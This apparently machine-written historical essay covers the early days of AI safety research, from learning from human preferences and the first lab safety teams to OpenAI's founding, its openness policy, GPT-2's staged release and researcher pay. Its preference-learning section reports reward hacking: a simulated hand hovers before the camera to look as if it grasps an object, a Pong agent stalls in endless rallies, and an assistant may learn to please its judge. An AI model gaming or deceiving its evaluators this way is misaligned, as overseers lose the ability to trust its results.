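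*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot example to introduce AI safety, alongside a newer list of problems from 2022. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original problems with real cases and finds that existing frameworks do not adequately address some aspects of those cases.

### Learning from human preferences

Reward hacking happens because it is hard to write down what one wants. People often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built a training method on this fact. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with a second neural network, a reward model, that learned to predict what people would like. The method repeats four steps:

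1. The program acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much reward as it can. The reward model supplies the reward.
2. The software picks two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. It prefers pairs about which several versions of the reward model disagree.
3. The person picks the better clip, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare.
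4. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the choices people have made so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and R is the total for the clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip B to clip A is

e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other.

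Suppose the task is to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. In clip A it hops forward, and in clip B it starts to tip over backwards. Early in training, before the reward model has learned to recognise backflips, it happens to give A a total reward of 1 and B a total of 0. The formula then gives B a 1/(2.72 + 1) = 27 per cent chance of being preferred. The person picks B, so training raises the reward for what happened in B and lowers it for what happened in A. If the totals become 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, the predicted chance for B rises to 55 per cent. The robot now gets more reward for tipping backwards, so it does so more often, and the person can choose between better and worse attempts at a flip in later clips. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random a tenth of the time, which would have made the first prediction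 29 per cent.

The robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same results as training with the true reward. The program also played the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, without learning from the score. With 5,500 comparisons, it learned most of the games to some degree, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a program trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for getting close to passing another car.

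The low cost was the main advance, because other researchers had already trained programs on human judgments in simpler settings. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and each comparison took three to five seconds. An Atari game needed about five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and about $25 of computing.

The experiments also produced new kinds of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More comparisons during training can correct the first fault. The second is more worrying, since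 the program had learned to satisfy the judge without doing the task, and a more capable system might be better at that.

The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2020 OpenAI used it to train models that summarise text, with people comparing summaries instead of clips. In early 2022 it applied the method to GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

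A piece of safety research had therefore helped create the product that set off the commercial boom in AI. Some people who worry about AI risk criticize the research for this. Christiano replied in 2023 that the method had probably brought the boom forward only slightly, and that researchers had to try simple ways of aligning models before working on harder ones. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened otherwise. But a model that follows instructions is easier to control and to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for this kind of safety work, and less reason to pay for work on dangers that customers never notice.

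### The first safety teams

The preference paper was also the first major joint project of the two laboratories' safety researchers. Christiano and Amodei were by then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg were at DeepMind. Judging by the papers from this period, each laboratory seems to have had a handful of safety researchers.

DeepMind's team grew partly out of Legg's small academic circle. Leike and Tom Everitt, who joined in 2018, had both written their doctorates under Marcus Hutter, as Legg had. Victoria Krakovna, another early member, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. At OpenAI, Christiano had come from theoretical computer science. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's collection of biographies of participants in its Puerto Rico conference, describes him as a doctoral student who blogged about AI and philanthropy.

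These teams worked differently from MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. Everitt and colleagues compared the research agendas of several groups and found that MIRI concentrated on mathematical foundations, such as how an agent should reason about improved versions of itself. DeepMind's and OpenAI's lists largely overlapped and consisted mostly of faults that an experimenter could produce in a program. The problems had also spread far from their source in AGI research. Everitt and colleagues wrote that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in an agenda from Berkeley's computer scientists.

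The laboratories still did some work on the long-term problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, addressed how people could judge work that is too long or difficult for them. Nobody can compare thousands of drafts of a novel, for example. The paper proposed first training simpler assistants, by the same method, to summarise the plot or check the prose, so that a person could judge the novel with their help. The scheme is appealing because each generation of systems helps people supervise the next. But it could fail if an assistant's small errors add up, or if the assistant learns to please its judge, as the simulated hand did.

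### The community and its critics

Social scientists have also asked why this particular group of people became convinced by the arguments for safety and gained so much influence over research.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues gave one answer in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied four places where the AI safety community forms its ideas. A summary of Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists these as web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Each activity brings people into the others. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club,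 find a forum, take advice on a career in AI safety and end up at a laboratory, where she still reads the forum for research ideas.

Much of their evidence comes from the early 2020s, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the community on a large scale, so it is less useful for explaining how the first safety teams formed. The guest list for Puerto Rico fits their account, since it included forum writers, grant-makers and future safety researchers. But it also included leading academics with no connection to effective altruism, and Russell had a reputation in AI long before the movement existed. Explaining how people came to believe something also doesn't settle whether it is true.

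A community like this can make mistakes that outsiders would catch. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who share funders, offices and sometimes homes, and who often publish on LessWrong instead of submitting to journals. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, funds Transformer itself and has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024. In reply, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for AI. Others in the community said that working with people you already know is quicker. These are good reasons for speed, but they don't answer the complaint, because working quickly doesn't stop a group from being wrong. Academic neglect is a better excuse, since David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, says that until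 recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", so the people who cared about it had to build their own institutions.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Gebru is a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement. They traced the ideas in the writings of AGI's promoters back through seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited the ambition to improve the human species from twentieth-century eugenics, and that this ambition, more than any practical need, explains why anyone set out to build AGI. In their view, the people who want to build AGI and the people who fear it belong to the same tradition,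 and both draw attention away from the harm AI does now. They also argue that engineers can't test a machine for safety if nobody has defined what it is for.

Some of those described objected strongly. In 2023, the transhumanist sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already answered an earlier version of the argument, saying that it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored transhumanists on the political left. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the effective altruist community, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything important, including whether to build AGI at all.

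The personal connections that Gebru and Torres describe are real. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, Goertzel wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and Legg met Thiel through the Singularity Summit. The link to eugenics explains less about why people wanted general machine intelligence. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted it in 1955, before most of these movements existed, and LeCun wanted human-level machines without showing sympathy for them. The strongest part of the paper is its objection about testing, which does not depend on this history. Amodei and colleagues had partly conceded that objection in 2016, when they wrote that a system may fail without warning in conditions that differ from its training.

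Gebru and Torres belong to a separate field, usually called AI ethics, which studies discrimination, accountability and other present harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped which authors had collaborated. In 83.1 per cent of the collaborations they counted, both authors came from the same field. If authors in two groups of about this size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be around 50 per cent.

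Other results in the study make the gap look less absolute. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 per cent had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. This mostly reflects how a few prolific authors connect everyone in AI research, rather than a few people holding these two fields together, because the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

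They offer two explanations for the gap. People in ethics often regard talk of extinction as a distraction that takes money and attention from those whom AI already harms. People with an engineering outlook may find demands for justice too vague to build into a system. Both complaints have some basis, but neither shows that the two kinds of work conflict. A method for supervising a system that makes too many decisions for people to check would be useful whether the concern is unfair lending or a disaster. The data begin in 2020, so they can't show when the fields separated. The organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference gave jobs, law and ethics as much time as human-level AI and the intelligence explosion.

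## Why was OpenAI founded?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in 2015 mainly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to be the first to build general intelligence. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led the engineering and the research, seem to have cared more about working on the problem themselves. All four said that AI should be safe and that everyone should benefit from it, but at the time they had few definite plans for achieving either.

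Most of the direct evidence is in the founders' emails, which became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from being purely a nonprofit. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A user of the LessWrong forum collected the emails released up to December 2024 in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

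### From a proposal to an announcement

In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could hire many of the 50 or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

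Altman feared that Google would build artificial general intelligence first, much as the American scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But their project was secret and belonged to a government, unlike the lab Altman planned.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". The mission was "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it whenever the right use was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Researchers would get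 shares in YC's startups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built.

This was an odd way to empower individuals, since five very rich people, none of them an AI researcher, would have made the final decisions. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman testified in 2026 that the founders thought no one person should be in charge of AGI, a condition that a committee of five barely meets.

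That summer Altman and Musk met several researchers over dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park. The guests included Dario Amodei, Sutskever of Google, and Brockman, who had recently left the payments company Stripe. Brockman later recalled that they discussed whether it was too late to start a laboratory that could compete with Google's, and that nobody could show that it was. He testified that Musk had also asked the table whether Demis Hassabis was evil, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead.

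By 20 November the project was called YC AI, and Altman planned to register it as a nonprofit with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board, who would later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The rule is the most concrete safety measure in the 2015 emails, and OpenAI left it out of the public announcement.

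Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC. He also thought that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC shares would confuse their incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The laboratory became independent but stayed a nonprofit. The new name followed within three weeks. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that he came up with the name and that "open" stood for open source, meaning software anyone may use and change. Brockman had asked him for ideas on 22 November, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

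The founders wrote the announcement largely to recruit researchers. Brockman told Musk that it should appeal to the people they wanted to hire, and that OpenAI should enter the field as a neutral group that talked about a win for humanity rather than for any one company. He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk also wanted public support, but on 8 December he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Both his draft of the opening and Altman's warned that the pay was low, but the final version instead described the work as difficult.

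OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wrote that because nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, the world needed a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director and Brockman was chief technology officer. The announcement did not mention Google or DeepMind, or repeat the aim that Altman had given Musk in June, to create the *first* general AI.

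### The billion dollars

OpenAI also announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. The named donors included Altman, Musk, Brockman, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian company Infosys. The press took the figure at face value. Higginbotham (2015), for example, reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that several technology giants had joined to invest $1 billion.

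Musk proposed the $1 billion figure. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but on 22 November Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, in total about a seventh of the announced sum. Brockman testified that he had intended to give $100,000 and never did.

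Accounts differ on how much Musk gave. He publicly claimed about $100 million in 2023, then about $44 million in his 2024 complaint, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, and $38 million in a later version of the suit, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). He was still the largest early donor. Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI later published, record Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70 per cent of the cash and that people named on the website "haven't contributed". His final share was about a third, so if he was right in 2017, most of the other donors' money arrived later.

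Musk chose the number for how it would sound, so it is poor evidence of what the founders could spend, but better evidence of whom they were comparing themselves to.

### How far the emails can be trusted

The emails seem genuine, since both sides have published some of the same ones with nearly identical text. But each side chose which emails to publish and which sentences to stress.

In the version of the June plan that The Decoder copied from Musk's complaint, Altman proposes a governing group of five but names only "you, and me", with Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz missing. Musk's lawyers may simply have wanted to protect people outside the case, but the cut makes the plan look like an agreement between two men. OpenAI made a more convenient cut in March 2024, when it quoted an email in which Sutskever told Musk it would be fine to stop sharing research. The quotation ended just before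 he wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI reproduced the whole email at the end of its post, where fewer people would read it.

Musk and OpenAI have each accused the other of quoting selectively. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted him calling OpenAI an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" but omitted the rest of the sentence, in which he was working out how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company. The fuller notes support OpenAI on this point. But OpenAI also chose where its own extracts would begin and end, and black bars cover whole paragraphs in several of the emails it published in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024).

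The collection is also limited because every 2015 email in it went to or came from Musk. None are between the researchers alone, and they reveal little about the calls and dinners where the founders probably settled the most important questions. The emails may therefore make Google seem more important than it was, because Musk was preoccupied with it. They are also a poor guide to what Altman privately thought, because he was writing to Musk, whose money and name he wanted. Their dates and proposals are reliable, and so are remarks that embarrass whoever released them.

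### Google and DeepMind

Fear of Google still has the strongest evidence of any motive, because that evidence predates the dispute and both sides confirm it. Altman gave it as his reason in the first email. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if it won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk gave the same reason in a July 2026 interview, saying he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026).

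Musk traces the idea to an argument with Larry Page of Google. He testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", Musk said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. The dates make this doubtful. Cade Metz and three colleagues at the *New York Times* placed the argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, two months after Altman's proposal, in which case it cannot have given Altman the idea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson placed it in 2013, which would mean Musk waited two years to act on it. The argument may well explain why Musk agreed to Altman's proposal.

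Musk also told the court that he "came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people" and provided all the initial funding. In the email of 25 May, Altman proposed a laboratory and Musk replied with four words, though the two men may have discussed it before. Even so, Musk was probably indispensable. Altman texted him in February 2023, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to Fortune (2026).

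### Safety and the distribution of power

Musk had been warning publicly about AI since 2014 and had given $10 million for safety research before OpenAI was founded. Altman's concern is harder to judge. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), suspects that he was copying Musk's language to win him over. Keach Hagey, in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives more weight to his long-standing interest in AI and his faith in technological progress.

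Altman gave Hagey interviews, but he and OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao, who relied on a large number of current and former employees. In the emails, Altman offers Musk almost exactly what Musk would want, which fits Hao's reading but also fits the simpler explanation that the two men agreed. Either way, the founders did little about safety in 2015 beyond the proposed rule on dangerous releases, and they wrote far more about hiring, money and publicity.

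The founders hoped to make AI safe mainly by spreading it widely. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that if many people had AI systems of similar strength, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk had written in his draft of the announcement that AI should extend "all individual human wills", and most of that phrase stayed in the final version. The idea of spreading AI widely links the fear of Google to the fear of AI, since both dangers grow if one organisation is far ahead.

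Opposition to concentrated power is less convincing as a personal motive. According to OpenAI, Musk asked in 2017 for majority ownership and full control of a proposed for-profit version. He seems to have objected to concentrated power mainly when Google had it. Altman's plan for five governors doesn't suggest a strong commitment to equality either.

### Scientific ambition and personal standing

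Brockman has written that he became interested in AI after school, when he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines. He had no research record in the subject, and OpenAI gave him a way into it. Sutskever already had as good a position as anyone in the field. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join, so he evidently wasn't after a higher salary. In February 2016, when Musk wondered why researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts, Sutskever replied that several other problems also stood in the way and that the field still lacked key ideas, which he expected "top people" to supply.

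Sutskever cared less about the organisation's form. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than its nonprofit or for-profit structure", he testified, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. He owned shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, but he had shown the same indifference in his emails and calls with Musk in 2017, before he had any. In *Genius Makers* (2021), Metz centres the story on the competition for a few dozen such researchers. On that view, Musk and Altman supplied a cause and the money, but whether there would be a laboratory depended on the researchers.

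Nobody admits to founding OpenAI for prestige, so the evidence for that motive is indirect. Hao points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman wrote that the most successful founders want to create something closer to a religion, and find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Musk's insistence in court on his role in the founding suggests that the credit matters to him. The evidence that the founders sought personal wealth in 2015 is weak. Musk's lawyers emphasized Brockman's private question "What will take me to $1B?" (Atkins, 2026), but he wrote it in 2017, when the founders were already discussing a for-profit company. When he joined in 2015, OpenAI was a nonprofit in which nobody could own shares.

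### What "open" meant

The founders described OpenAI's openness differently to different audiences. On the day of the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. In the announcement, OpenAI more cautiously said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk's lawyers showed the jury the founding charter, which Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* quotes as promising "open source technology for the public benefit". The sentence in the charter continues "when applicable", which let OpenAI decide when the promise applied.

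OpenAI's announcement exists in two versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on the same day, reproduces the founders' hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". An editor may only have been tidying an awkward phrase, but "safely" was the only sign in that passage that distribution might have limits.

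Levy asked what would happen if a Dr Evil used OpenAI's work. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AI systems working together would stop the occasional bad one. Six days later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He worried less about a villain than about a careless builder, who means no harm but switches on the first system that works. A careful builder needs time to make a machine safe. If she publishes each advance, the careless one can copy it, skip the safety work and finish first.

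Alexander's objection assumes that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. It also assumes a hard takeoff, in which AI rises from human level to far above it so quickly that the first system to get there leaves Altman's many good AIs no time to respond. Alexander accepted that openness might be wise if AI improved slowly, because the greater danger would then be a small group with too much power.

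In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the near term, since it spreads useful technology sooner, but he worried about the period just before very advanced AI. A laboratory that needs a year to test its system has time to do so if it is two years ahead of its nearest rival. But publishing everything along the way might reduce that lead to three months, and the laboratory would then have to cut the tests short or let the rival overtake it. Bostrom still thought laboratories should be open about their safety methods and goals, because this helps a rival to be careful without helping it much to catch up.

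OpenAI's founders discussed the objection almost immediately. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published copy sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to the others. Sutskever summarised the argument accurately and largely accepted it. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly the medium term because it helped to recruit people. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony about what the name meant.

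So within a month of the launch, at least two of the founders privately saw openness as a temporary policy that was useful for hiring. Calling the public promise a lie would be too strong. Altman had told Musk in June that they would need to discuss what to withhold, and the following March Brockman prepared a similar answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Even so, a researcher who joined because of what Altman told Levy would have expected something different.

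Sutskever's plan also required a laboratory to know when to become less open, but a hard takeoff might give little warning. The laboratory also could not take back what it had already published. His answer works best if progress is gradual, but Alexander's objection was already weaker in that case.

### GPT-2

OpenAI first held back a major result, the language model GPT-2, in February 2019. It had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages. Given two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model continued with a fluent news report. OpenAI worried that people would use such a model to produce fake news, send spam or impersonate others, so it released GPT-2 in stages and watched for abuse.

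| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million weights |
| August | 774 million weights |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion weights (the full model) |

OpenAI published a paper explaining the design and the results but withheld the trained network, the data and the training code, almost the reverse of what Sutskever had described. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others said that outsiders needed the full version to check the claims or study how to detect the model's output. Supporters answered that a fairly harmless model was the right one to practise on, because a laboratory that had never delayed a release would handle a dangerous model badly.

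In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2 model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own copy. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in computing. Research that OpenAI cited that month found that people judged articles written by GPT-2 credible 72 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A few months of observation could not show whether the model was never very dangerous or the people who might have abused it had not yet learned how.

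OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 but never released its weights. With GPT-4, in 2023, it stopped publishing even the size of the network, citing competition and safety. Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI would have to stop sharing its research, and in 2023 he told The Verge that it had been "flat out" wrong to share it so openly.

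## How did the labs recruit researchers and organise their work?

OpenAI and DeepMind recruited from the same small pool of specialists, and both could offer full-time work on general intelligence, which few other employers did. OpenAI also promised to share its research, partly to hire people who could earn more at Google. At DeepMind, Demis Hassabis set a research programme and teams competed to advance it. OpenAI began with little structure, then turned in 2017 to a few large projects.

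### OpenAI's first offers

In November 2015, when the OpenAI project was still part of Y Combinator (YC), Greg Brockman was offering researchers $175,000 a year. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, they would also get 0.25 per cent of each batch of start-ups that YC funded while they were there, and unlimited holiday, with four weeks recommended. Elon Musk preferred a cash bonus that researchers could exchange for shares in YC or possibly in his rocket company, SpaceX.

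On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new lab. He had heard that DeepMind staff were already cornering people at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever had firmly agreed to join. Sutskever gave his word shortly after noon, a little over an hour before the announcement was due. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked the team to promise to ignore all counter-offers.

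DeepMind's offers may have been smaller than Altman feared, since he was passing on a rumour in an email that also asked for money. When Brockman listed rival pay two months later, the only DeepMind figure he gave was $250,000, for John Schulman, who thought he could have got $300,000. But other companies tried hard to keep people away from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, another member of the founding team, told *Wired* in 2016 that he had turned down "borderline crazy" sums, and that the companies seemed to want to stop OpenAI as much as to hire him. According to The Indian Express, Musk testified that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever, and that Page refused to speak to Musk ever again.

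In February 2016, Brockman asked how much OpenAI should pay its next recruits. His standard offer was by then $175,000 plus a performance-based bonus of $125,000, which recruits could take in YC shares. They would have to wait eight years to sell the shares, so he discounted the value by 20 per cent for each year. Shares that would be worth $750,000 in eight years therefore counted as $125,000. Musk told him to go higher and said that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" without the best people. Business Insider's *Sam Altman once told Elon Musk he worried Google Deepmind was trying* (2024) mistakenly presents this remark as part of the December exchange.

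### What the recruits gave up

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to disclose its highest earners' pay in tax filings, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects. The table compares that pay with what rivals paid or offered. The rivals' figures come from Brockman's February email, except in Sutskever's case.

| Researcher | Rival pay per year | OpenAI, 2016 | OpenAI, 2017 | OpenAI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
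| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | not listed | $508,584 | not listed |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google, mostly shares) | $808,243 | left | – |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 |

Sutskever earned about $2.8 million from OpenAI in those three years. If Google had paid him $6 million a year, he would have earned about $15 million more. Observer reported that he confirmed the $6 million figure in court a decade later, and older evidence also supports it. In August 2017, Brockman remarked that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by leaving Google. The following year, Sutskever said he had turned down "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*).

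Zaremba gave up about $740,000 in 2017, assuming Facebook would have honoured an offer it never put in writing. Goodfellow and Schulman gave up little or nothing in cash. Goodfellow, who had invented a method for making neural networks generate realistic images, joined OpenAI in March 2016 and by December had earned more than Google had paid him in a year, though his OpenAI earnings included a signing bonus. In Schulman's first full year, OpenAI paid him slightly more than DeepMind had offered, and in his second it paid him more than twice as much.

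The filings can also omit rewards from other sources. They list $264,201 for Brockman in 2017, but that year Altman also gave him a stake in the family office that manages Altman's personal wealth. The stake was worth $10 million at the time, according to The Indian Express. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk that Brockman would now have "a greater allegiance to Sam", and Musk forwarded the warning to Brockman with two question marks.

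Sutskever and Goodfellow together received about 38 per cent of the $7.06 million that OpenAI reported spending on pay and benefits in 2016. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that such pay made sense because an employer who hires a star is also hiring everyone the star attracts. On launch day, Musk had advised the founding team to take a cheaper approach by looking for brilliant people who had not finished their degrees and hiring them before they made a breakthrough.

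DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, Hodson reports, or about $260 million at that year's exchange rate. OpenAI spent $15.8 million, roughly a sixteenth as much. DeepMind had more than 500 people, so it spent at most £400,000 (about $520,000) per person, compared with roughly $290,000 at OpenAI. These averages are only a rough guide to pay, because DeepMind's total may include share awards, which OpenAI could not offer.

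### Did the mission matter more than money?

Altman told Musk that the founding team were "all motivated by the mission", and Sutskever's choice to join is hard to explain any other way. Nobody at OpenAI could own shares in it then, so he was not accepting a lower salary in the hope that shares would make him rich. Zaremba said the extravagant offers had put him off the companies that made them. Metz thought OpenAI's promises to share much of its work and avoid creating dangerous technology appealed to idealists.

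Money mattered to at least one of the people who turned OpenAI down. In February 2016 Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares. Brockman thought Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" to OpenAI but was worried about taking such a large pay cut. Tulloch stayed at Facebook and did not join OpenAI until 2023. Brockman also suspected that OpenAI had lost an intern because Facebook paid the same $9,000 a month and added free housing. DeepMind, like OpenAI, had a mission, and Brockman did not expect to recruit Alex Graves from there because he considered him a "DeepMind loyalist". He ranked Graves as one of the two best scientists OpenAI lacked.

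Several people soon left OpenAI. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist from Berkeley, left with two colleagues to start a robotics company. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding team, went to run AI at Tesla while Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was still on OpenAI's board. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only" over pay.

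That explanation of these departures is doubtful. OpenAI had paid Goodfellow as much as Google did, and it paid Abbeel $658,077 in 2017. Brockman was also asking Musk for more resources, so he had a reason to describe a problem that money could solve. According to Gold and Delouya, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had demotivated key researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale improved when Musk resigned in 2018. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, so his account also needs some caution.

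Hodson found that people rarely left DeepMind and that many felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. But the founders and early employees were still waiting for money from the company's 2014 sale, and they could take it with them only after several years. As the end of that period approached in 2019, a few engineers left. The fact that staff stayed until then is therefore weak evidence about their motives.

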